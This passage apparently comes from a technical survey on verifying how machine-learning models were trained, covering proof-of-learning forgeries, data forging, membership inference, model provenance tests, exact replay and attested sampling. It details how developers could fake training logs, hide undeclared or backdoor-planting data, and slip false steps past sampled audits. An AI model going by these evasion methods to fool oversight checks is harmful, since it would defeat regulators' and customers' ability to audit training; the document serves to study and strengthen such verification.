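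They make two assumptions. The first is that no training program can produce the model with less computation than the owner's, unless the stolen weights are built into the program. The second is that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update, unless the program gives the same update whatever the data. If both hold, a forgery that takes less computation than the original training must contain either a doctored program or unnatural data. But together the assumptions nearly presuppose the answer that Fang and colleagues could not establish.

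Chang and colleagues then prove that the checkpoints of a doctored run depend less on the training data than those of an honest run do:

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

D is the honest data and T the honest series of checkpoints, D′ and T′ are their counterparts in the doctored run, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An honest update depends on the batch, while a doctored one moves toward the stolen weights whatever the batch contains. Nobody can measure mutual information directly for hundreds of checkpoints with hundreds of thousands of weights each, so the verifier tries to reconstruct the data instead. It starts with a small set of artificial images, trains on them from one of the prover's checkpoints, and adjusts the images until the resulting weights are close to those of a later checkpoint. After 300 rounds over different stretches of the log,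 it trains three new models on the images and tests them on real ones. The claimant whose log yields the most accurate models wins, and the owner never has to hand over its training data.

The experiments compared one honest log with seven forged ones, including versions of the forgeries above. Each figure in the table is the accuracy obtained from the honest log divided by the accuracy from the best forgery, so the verifier chooses correctly when the figure is above 1. Each column is for a different number of artificial images.

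| Model and data | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The verifier picked the right log in all six settings when it had enough images, but often picked a forgery when it had too few. The margin tended to grow with the size of the model, though a margin of 7% is small for a court case. Chang and colleagues give no running times, but they note that using more images takes more work, which could be very heavy for large language models. Most methods for reconstructing data this way are also designed for images, not text.

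### Commitments and assigned seeds

The timestamp that the 2021 scheme already put on the log is a simpler way to establish precedence, and it does not depend on learning theory. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping it, along with hashes of the data, which force a forger to prepare the data for every step before knowing which steps the verifier will check. The timestamp works only if the verifier has a trustworthy clock, such as a public ledger, and the owner committed the log before the theft. It shows who committed a log first, but not whether the log is genuine.

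Commitments made throughout the run are stronger than a single commitment at the end. A forger who needs the final weights as a starting point cannot begin until they exist, and by then an honest prover that publishes a hash every day has already fixed most of its log.

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues also prevent the prover from choosing the random seed. Their protocol derives it from the latest entry on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and the prover's identity. The seed determines the order of the batches, so a log prepared in advance, or copied from someone else, will not match. They say that this replaces the tolerance, and their verifier checks for an exact match. But a seed does not remove rounding noise, and they concede in a footnote that different machines round differently. They suggest using high precision with a very small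 tolerance. Their experiments used a single type of GPU.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues also lower the security requirement. Their scheme is for people who train models for payment, and it aims to make cheating a bad bargain instead of catching every cheat. Suppose a prover does a share ρ of the work honestly and skips the rest. Without competition from other provers, its expected profit is

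u(ρ) = Q(ρ)R − (1 − Q(ρ))γR − ρM

where R is the payment, M the cost of doing all the work, Q(ρ) the chance of passing verification, and γR the fine for failing. The scheme works if u is highest at ρ = 1.

For example, suppose the job costs $1 million and pays $2 million, there is no fine, and the verifier checks 5 of 1,000 stages at random. An honest prover earns $1 million. A prover who skips half the stages passes about 3% of the time and loses about $440,000 on average. Skipping a single stage saves $1,000 but carries a 0.5% risk of losing the $2 million, an average loss of $10,000. Zhao and colleagues prove that without a fine, the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, and that with a fine comparable to the payment, a constant number is enough. In their tests on small image classifiers, every forgery that falsified all the stages failed even when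 the verifier checked only one.

The arithmetic changes if the prover gains something other than saved work. In the same example, a provider who plants a backdoor in one stage comes out ahead if the backdoor is worth more than about $10,000 to it. *OVIG*, which uses deposits and fines in a similar way, includes this private gain in its condition for honesty to pay:

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

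Here p is the chance that the audit detects the deviation, η the chance that it wrongly fails an honest provider, L the fine, C − C′ the saving from cheating and V the private gain. If p is no greater than η, no fine is large enough to deter cheating. *OVIG* assumes an η of 0.5%, which equals the chance of catching the single altered stage in the example. The checks added 14.3% to the computation in the paper's main test. The scheme assumes that most members of the auditing committee are honest and that providers respond to financial incentives.

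Auditors also have a financial reason to cheat. If the scheme deters all cheating by provers, an auditor who approves every log without looking will never be wrong and will save the cost of checking. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can keep both sides honest if checking costs something and auditors report only "pass" or "fail". To fix this, they have the prover train some stages (20% in the experiments) with one of two alternative seeds, which doesn't harm the model. Auditors earn a reward for identifying these stages correctly and pay a penalty for wrong guesses, so they have to replay the training.

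### A thief and a developer with something to hide

Most of this work concerns a thief who invents a training history for someone else's model. A regulator has to deal with someone in a very different position, the real trainer, who may give a false account of its own run.

| | Thief | Misreporting developer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the real checkpoints, seeds and batch order | No | Yes |
| Needs to falsify | The whole history | Perhaps one dataset or one reward |
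| Can gain from a forgery that costs as much as training | Rarely | Yes |
| Can start preparing | After the theft | Before the declared run begins |
| Faces a rival with an honest log | Usually | No |

The provider in *OVIG* is in between. It does the training itself, but the customer fixes the data, settings and seeds beforehand, so the verifier knows what should have happened. A developer reporting to a regulator chooses these itself. Liu and Sharma assume this more powerful kind of trainer, which fully controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage.

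The findings about tolerance fully apply to the regulator's case. If a replay passes regardless of which data are declared, a developer can substitute one dataset for another in the record. The developer may not even need a crude forgery, because it has all the intermediate weights, which a thief lacks. Fang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already worked on reconstructing updates between two known sets of weights from the same run. Checking only the largest updates is a weakness here too. Random selection after a commitment is again the remedy, although a developer with only a few steps to hide has a good chance of escaping detection.

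The unsolved question about other paths to the final weights matters much less here. Even a proof that every other path takes as much computation as training would not stop a developer who is willing to do that much computation, or who keeps the true path and changes the description of a few steps. The method of Chang and colleagues does not work for a regulator, because it picks the best of several logs and the regulator has only one. It also would not expose an undeclared dataset, because the training on it was real. Fines can work if they are large enough, but a developer may gain the right to sell a model worth billions, and a government training a forbidden model may not care about money.

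Timestamps lose their original purpose, because nobody disputes who trained the model. Commitments made during training are still useful, because they stop a developer from rewriting the record after seeing how the model turned out. To get around them, the developer would have to train the model secretly first, then stage a declared run that appears to lead to the same weights, publishing hashes on schedule. The secret training would need its own chips and electricity, and the log of the declared run would not show it.

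## Checking which data a model was trained on, from 2021 to 2026

A developer has the true checkpoints, so it can hide a dataset by changing only the declared data. Researchers first studied this kind of forgery because of privacy law. European law gives people a right to have companies delete their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data may have to make the model "unlearn" it. Thudi and colleagues asked how a company could prove that its model had unlearned the data.

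The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain it from the start without that data. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until they resemble the ones retraining would have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that this resemblance doesn't prove the data was removed, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without it. Suppose two people contributed identical photographs and one of them withdraws. The developer could replace that person's photograph with the other one in the training record and leave the model unchanged.

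### Different batches, nearly the same update

The two examples can differ as long as they produce the same gradient. In the one-weight model described earlier, an example with input 3 and desired output 9 moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. An example with input 1 and desired output 11 has a gradient of 2 × (2 − 11) × 1 = −18, so it also moves the weight to 2.18. Nobody can tell from the two checkpoints which example the developer used. But the gradients match only when the weight is 2. At 2.18 they are −14.76 and −17.64, so a forger needs a new substitute for every step.

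Thudi and colleagues call this forgeability. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for any log of training on D, someone can replace each batch with one from D′, keep the same weights, and still have a valid log. A log is valid if every replayed step ends within the tolerance of the next checkpoint.

They prove that forging gets easier as batches get larger. An update averages the effects of the b examples in a batch. If the effects of single examples have a total variance of σ², the chance that a batch's update lies a distance ε or more from the mean is at most

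σ² / (bε²)

With large batches, nearly all updates are therefore close to the mean and to each other. The proof assumes that both datasets come from the same source, so it does not cover a developer who trains on computer viruses and claims the data was news articles.

Thudi and colleagues found a substitute by drawing many random batches that omitted the unwanted example and keeping the one whose update was closest to the original batch's. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 images. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew all the substitutes from 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

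Kong and colleagues used the same idea to deny that a model was trained on a particular example. A membership inference test guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model does better on it than expected. The accused developer can respond with a training log that omits the example. Kong and colleagues produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Their checks for a valid log were easier to pass than a careful replay would be. The log had to lead to a model very close to the real one, and standard membership tests had to give the same answers for both models.

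Their method fails for unusual examples, because nothing else in the dataset moves the weights in the same direction. This helps a regulator somewhat, since a developer will find it harder to deny training on a text unlike anything else in its data than on one of many similar news articles.

### Telling a forged batch from hardware noise

Neither team compared its forgery errors with the errors of honest replay. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forgery errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training.

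Replacing a single example was easier. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training. In other settings, it ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times that noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. The forger has to succeed every time the example comes up, including early in training, when the model still gets it badly wrong and the example's gradient is large.

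A language model may see each text only once, as part of a very large batch. Open-1B's batches averaged about 5 million tokens, so a 500-token article would make up one ten-thousandth of a batch. A developer might well be able to credibly deny training on a single article in such a run, but the experiments did not test batches larger than 2,000 examples.

Researchers disagree about how much error a verifier should accept. Suliman and colleagues discuss an earlier paper in which Baluta and colleagues accept none and prove that the existing forgeries cannot meet that standard. A verifier can apply that standard if it has the developer's hardware and software. With deterministic options on, replay on the same type of GPU gave no error. On another type of GPU, the error was about 10⁻⁶, 100 times the noise the verifier would have measured in ordinary replays on its own machine. A verifier that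 set its tolerance from those replays would reject an honest developer who used a different type of GPU.

Nobody has ruled out a forgery with no error. The substitute in the one-weight example was easy to find because the desired output could be any number. But a substitute image must have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label from a fixed list. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact substitute within those limits may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

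### A data order the developer cannot choose

These forgeries all depend on choosing which examples go into a batch. Choi and colleagues' protocol, proof of training data, removes that choice. The prover hands over a training transcript, T = {D, M, W}, containing the dataset (D), the settings and code (M), and the checkpoints (W). Unlike the 2021 scheme, the protocol is also meant to stop forgers willing to use more computing power than the original training took.

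Before training, the prover computes a seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and ∘ means joining end to end. The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public algorithm turns the seed s into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. If the prover later changes one character of one document, the seed and the whole order change, and the existing checkpoints no longer fit the record.

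A developer could still plan to cheat from the start by committing to a clean dataset, training in the resulting order, and secretly substituting a different document whenever a certain one comes up. *zkUnlearner* (2025) also selects batches with randomness that outsiders can check, but acknowledges that this does not help if the two documents produce the same gradient. A near-copy teaches the model almost the same thing, though, so this loophole matters more for consent and copyright than for dangerous capabilities.

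The protocol also requires the data to exist before the model starts training on them. Choi and colleagues extended it to data that arrive in large instalments, each with its own seed, but could not extend it to reinforcement learning, where the text does not exist in advance.

### What a model briefly remembers

The verifier now has to check that the checkpoints fit the declared order, preferably without replaying the whole run. Choi and colleagues make use of the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar new text, an advantage that fades as training goes on. They measure it for a data point d and a checkpoint W as

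M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − L(d, W)

The held-out data come from the end of the shuffled order, and the developer does not train on them. If the average loss on them is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. The tests use the change in M over a segment, which is the stretch of training between two checkpoints:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after training on that segment. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, for which the research group EleutherAI has published the exact data order. The pattern was clearer in the larger models, and in the smallest it was weak near the end of training.

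To test the order, the verifier samples points from a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half should be above it. If 70 out of 100 are, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

A related test puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that, say, 10% of held-out points fall below. A skipped point behaves like a held-out point, so it has a 10% chance of falling below this value, whereas points that the model did train on rarely do. If 2% of the declared points fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them. In general,

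share skipped ≤ (share of declared points below the value) ÷ (share of held-out points below it)

This assumes that the developer skipped points at random.

With a 1% sample, the tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier calculates about four losses for each sampled point, and each loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on that point (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). For Open-1B, that would be about 18 days on one H100 chip, compared with 1,334 chip-days for the training run. Hashing the dataset and replaying any suspicious segments would take additional computation.

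### Skipped data and added data

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2.

| False record | Memorization tests | Movement of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Distinguish all three from honest training | Not the main test |
| Hides 50% more web text in one segment | No visible change | Suspiciously large |
| Hides 5% more data, all of it computer code, in one segment | No visible change | Suspiciously large |
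| Joins two separate runs | Memory of earlier segments stops at the join | Sudden jump |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Usual pattern is missing | Forger can split the jump into small steps |

The tests for skipped data also help detect substitution. If a developer replaces some declared data with the same amount of secret data, the replaced part shows up as skipped. The verifier uses a high estimate of skipped data to decide which segments to replay, because the estimate alone does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

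Memorization tests cannot find added data directly, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Liu and Sharma also conclude that these tests rarely detect additions. Measuring how far the weights moved did reveal the large additions in the table, but the verifier must first know how far the weights should have moved. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating this by replaying random segments of the run, which would also catch a developer who spread the extra data over much of it. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot yet rule out that a developer added a copyrighted book or data that plants a backdoor. A developer might also hide an addition by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared.

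The protocol defeated every attack published by 2023, but *OVIG* reports that a later one, the targeted attack described above, got past it in at least one setting.

### Tracing a model without its developer's help

Outsiders can check some claims about training without a transcript. Models memorize recent data best, so a finished model retains a faint trace of the order of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to test whether one model derives from another. The tester needs the training order of the original model. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the original's training data, ranks the texts by this probability, and calculates the correlation with their position in the training order. If the original's developer shuffled the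 data and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, whatever data the suspect's developer used. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 10,000 texts, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.01 about one time in six. With a million texts, the probability is less than 1 in 10²².

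Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found strong evidence (a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰) that one of the original models, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was mislabelled. According to its documentation, EleutherAI trained it on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the model's memory matched the order of the version with duplicates. Finding this didn't require replaying any training, but it did require both data orders, which EleutherAI had published. Other developers could release part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

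*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which checks whether one model derives from another. It requires the weights of both models but no training records. The tester pairs each hidden unit (one of the intermediate values that a layer computes) in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so two models trained from separate random starts have no numbering in common, and the pairing is random if the models are unrelated. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

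The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. These models included Llemma, whose developers had continued training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built another version that first aligns the units by how they respond to inputs. This version withstands renumbering and works across different architectures, but its p-values aren't exact.

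A regulator could use these tests to check a developer's claim to have started from random weights. Unlike the 2021 test of the starting weights, they work on the finished model, so the developer cannot pass by supplying a false first checkpoint. However, the regulator can compare the model only with originals whose weights or training order it has, so it would miss a copy of a secret model.

### Why it is easier to show that data were used

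Researchers have often proposed membership inference as evidence in copyright disputes. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this evidence is unsound because nobody can tell how often it would wrongly indicate that a developer had used a work. Measuring that error rate would require training the same model again without the disputed work, which is far too expensive and requires knowledge that only the developer has. Texts written after the model's training are a poor comparison because they differ from the work in other ways, such as mentioning later events. Unpublished drafts are a poor comparison too, because other people write about a book once it is published, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

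Authors can get sound evidence that a model was trained on their work if they plan ahead. For example, a newspaper can add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. If a model was not trained on the article, the chance that it ranks that number among the 1,000 most probable of the billion possibilities is at most one in a million. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks as sound evidence, along with long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

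*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) lets the tester choose the false-accusation rate in advance by comparing a suspected text with similar texts that were not in the training data. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 comparison texts, and the guarantee depends on how well they match the suspected text. If the suspected text does not stand out from them, the result is inconclusive.

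One clear trace of a text in a model shows that the developer used it, but no number of failed tests can show that the text was left out, because the model may have seen it once, early in training, and kept no measurable trace. Evidence of exclusion has to come from a complete training record that also accounts for the starting weights, and the replay tolerance must be too small to hide the use of the forbidden text.

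### Synthetic data and distillation

A regulator may need more than a perfect training record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to tie every batch to a committed dataset, but someone still has to examine what the dataset contains. Much of it may be synthetic, meaning another model generated it. If that model was trained on a forbidden book, its summaries and paraphrases could pass on the book's contents, even though a search for the book's exact sentences would find nothing.

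Distillation, the training of a new model on an existing one's answers, creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. The log of such training would be genuine, and the provenance tests may not expose the distillation either. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its source because the two started from separate random weights, and the models that Kuditipudi and colleagues traced had all inherited their original's weights.

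To deal with this, a verifier would have to find out which model wrote the synthetic text, what prompts the developer used, and what data that model was itself trained on. As with logs for trained starting weights, one missing record leaves the history incomplete. For example, a developer that bought synthetic text through a competitor's paid API has no training record for the competitor's model.

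If the developer does not say which model generated the synthetic text, a company that suspects its own model was used could test the declared dataset. One version of the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs only the text, and counts how many short phrases it shares with each part of the suspected model's training data. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of generated text and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. A large synthetic dataset could easily contain that much. The test became much weaker when the generated text was repetitive, and mixing in text from other sources would probably weaken it too. A positive result would identify one source of the synthetic text, but a negative result would not rule out any source.

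## From approximate to exact replay, 2024 to 2026

Most of the forgeries described so far fit inside the tolerance that a verifier allows for rounding noise. If every computer running the same training steps produced the same bits, the verifier would need no tolerance and could compare hashes instead of distances. Changing even one weight would then change the hash, and a false batch would pass only if it gave exactly the same update as the real one.

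### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues do each layer's arithmetic in a higher precision than the client asked for, then round the result to the requested precision. In their experiments, they calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits. Results from two types of GPU usually differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding normally removes the difference. It fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both are rounded to one decimal place, for example, the trainer's 0.2499 becomes 0.2 and the auditor's 0.2501 becomes 0.3.

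The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But doing this for every result would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 0.2999 and rounds up to 0.3, while the auditor gets 0.3001, rounding up would take the auditor to 0.4. So the trainer logs a direction only for results near a boundary and marks the others "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log is a larger burden than the extra time, since it took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run, while the model itself fits into 100 megabytes. The auditor needed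 only 20 to 25 of the logged directions in each step, but nobody knows how to predict which ones.

A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU could also misuse the log. The trainer can pick either direction wherever the auditor will copy its choice, so n such places give it 2ⁿ slightly different models to choose from. All of them come from the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they have not proved it.

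*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing guarantees the disagreements will stay within the extra bits. The method also prevents developers from using the fast low-precision arithmetic they now prefer.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Arun and colleagues, most of them at Gensyn, instead wrote a library called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Multiplying two matrices produces a table of numbers, each of which is a long sum. RepOps lets a GPU work on many sums at once but always adds the terms within each sum one after another. On an A100 GPU, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with standard software, and on the much smaller T4 it took 374% longer. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. This version worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

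Gensyn extended the library for Open-1B, and Donaghy and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition was not enough, because chips also differ in other ways. Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed gives different numbers on different makes of chip. The team imposed a single convention for each of these differences on every chip. They also fixed the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their gradients, so that a single computer can replay a step by doing each GPU's share in turn.

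Standard software would have trained the same model 5.2 times as fast on those 48 GPUs. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers to keep the gap that small. With 16-bit numbers, the reproducible software was 12 times slower than the standard software on eight GPUs. At the speeds Gensyn measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step. But Gensyn published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor would need about half a day to check a step halfway between two of them.

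### Making the order irrelevant

If a computer adds numbers without rounding, their order doesn't affect the result. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that sums often already need no rounding in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent chips support. Each number in this format is one of a few values, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, times a scale that it shares with 31 others. Leaving the scales aside, the product of two such values is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36, or 144 units of 0.25. Chips add these products in a format that holds every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. If all the scales are equal, a chip can add more than 116,000 products before it might have to round.

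In practice the scales differ, so CertiSum runs a quick check to find results that are certain to be exact and recalculates the rest with a slower, exact method. For some operations, including attention, it uses the exact method from the start. Over 200 training steps, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. On AMD chips, training models with 8 to 14 billion weights took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training with larger inputs, and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. This overhead is much smaller than Open-1B's, but nobody has yet used the method for a full training run.

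Exact replay adds even less overhead if the verifier has the same hardware as the prover. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a training library that gives identical results when the chips and the division of work stay the same. *ReplayAudit* exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Identical results are also useful to developers. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit for bit to find bugs in large-scale training, where a small fault can stay hidden for weeks.

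### Finding the first disputed step

When honest results always match, a mismatch shows that someone departed from the agreed training, but not who. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. If the results differ, the trainer's and auditor's hash trees are compared to find the first checkpoint where they differ. A judge with little computing power can then rerun only the training steps just before that checkpoint to determine who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of its tree loses the dispute. The client can hire several auditors, and a false run will be exposed as long as at least one of them is honest.

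In the scheme proposed by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two or more providers from the start. If their results differ, a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first point of disagreement. Suppose the run has a million steps and each provider kept a hash every 10,000 steps. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The providers rerun those 10,000 steps and report a hash every 100 steps, then rerun the 100 steps in which they diverge and report every hash. Finding the false step takes each provider 10,100 steps of extra training, about 1% of the run.

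The search then continues inside that step. Each provider lists the operations in the step, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what went into it, the referee can settle this using the client's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee performs that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

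The referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining one. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude, or share a fault because they use the same data centre.

Both schemes require someone to repeat the entire run with full access to the data and weights. A company paying for a small fine-tuning job may accept this, but a regulator could rarely afford to repeat the run for a large model.

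### Replay on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma avoid the second run by having the trainer's own computers replay a few steps during training. Their software produces a certificate, called a witness, that a verifier can check later with little computation. The trainer controls everything on its computers except a small program, the attestor, which holds the signing keys and chooses the steps to replay.

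The certificate is a chain of signed records. The first record contains a random number issued only for this run, hashes of the starting weights and the training program, and the first public key. The second contains hashes of the attesting software, and each later record covers one training step. Every record includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter a record without breaking the chain. The attestor signs each record with a new key derived from the previous one, so someone who steals a key in the middle of a run cannot re-sign the earlier records.

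For each step, the attestor works in a fixed order:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and secret material, and turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below a set probability p, such as 0.01, it restores the old state, replays the step and compares the results.

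The trainer commits to the outcome of a step before it can know whether the attestor will check that step. The replay follows almost immediately on the same chips, so the arithmetic does not have to give the same results on different hardware.

A replay would prove little if the training program could fetch extra data. Liu and Sharma therefore have the trainer compile its training step into a sealed program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The standard libraries JAX and PyTorch can already export such programs. The attestor also measures the program's size, because a very large program could contain a hidden dataset. The verifier does not need to see the program, only a hash showing that the trainer used the same one throughout. This protects trade secrets, but a regulator that wanted to confirm the training objective would have to see the program itself.

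Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the attestor first shrinks them with a projection and hashes only the result. Suppose a row of a weight matrix has three weights, and the projection reduces them to the number 0.6w₁ + 0.64w₂ + 0.48w₃. Changing only one weight always changes this number. To keep it the same, a cheat has to change at least two weights, for example by raising w₁ by 0.64 and lowering w₂ by 0.6. In general, if the projection reduces each row to l numbers, keeping them all the same requires changing at least l + 1 weights in the row. When the trainer saves a checkpoint for release, the attestor also hashes all of the checkpoint's weights.

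The attestor records a hash of the whole data batch and a short hash of every passage of a fixed length. To check whether the trainer used a certain passage, a verifier can hash it and search the certificate. If the certificate is complete and has no match, the passage was not in the data word for word. The certificate is large because it contains nearly one short hash per token. At an assumed 8 bytes each, the hashes for Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take 3.2 terabytes.

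### How much a random sample catches

If the attestor checks each step with probability p and a replay always exposes a false step, then all k false steps escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

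Checking 1% of steps therefore works well against a developer who uses undeclared data throughout a run, but the attestor would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching a single false step. The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not the amount of undeclared data. In the longest phase of Open-1B's training, each batch held 1,152 sequences of text, so a few hundred poisoned texts would have fitted into one step.

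The verifier must also prevent a trainer from discarding a failed certificate and trying again. A run with 300 false steps passes about 5% of the time, so a trainer with unlimited attempts would pass after about 20 on average. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. In practice, the verifier would need some way to tell cheating from ordinary crashes. For example, engineering problems split Open-1B's training into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

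An auditor could try to improve the odds of catching a false step by checking suspicious steps more often. *ReplayAudit* ranks the sealed records by changes in the loss and by the size of the updates, then samples more heavily from the top of the list. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, the top group included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. For a 90% chance of selecting a false step, this method took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling in two tests with false learning rates, but 38% more in a test with skipped updates. The team chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. A provider could also report smoother figures to keep its false steps out of the top group.

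### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes. They also prove that a run with k false steps passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is an upper limit on the chance that one false step escapes. If the false step produces the wrong optimizer state, ε is 1 − p, as in the table, because the replay compares the whole state. False weights are harder to catch. The replay compares only the projected weights and one weight chosen at random. A trainer could leave the optimizer state as an honest step would and alter the weights only in ways that the projection misses. The attestor would then have to pick one of the altered weights by luck, and the limit becomes

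ε = 1 − p × G/N

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that the trainer must alter to stay hidden.

This guarantee is very weak. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights, the projection reduces each row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers, and p is 1%. A trainer who alters 21 weights in one row has only about a one in ten billion chance of being caught per step. Even if the trainer must alter every row to achieve anything useful, the guaranteed chance is about one in 10,000 per step, and a 95% chance of detection requires nearly 30,000 false steps instead of 300. The figures in the table still apply to a trainer who only adds undeclared text, because the resulting update would almost certainly change the projected weights.

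Liu and Sharma tested whether a more careful attacker could exploit this weakness. They tried to change the answers that a model with 100 million weights gave to certain texts, while keeping its other answers and its projected weights the same. In one version, they removed the part of each update that the projection would register. The projection still exposed every altered model they plotted. With perfect arithmetic, it would not register such changes, so the detections probably came from small rounding errors, which an attacker might find a way to reduce.

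### Tests on models with up to 2 billion weights

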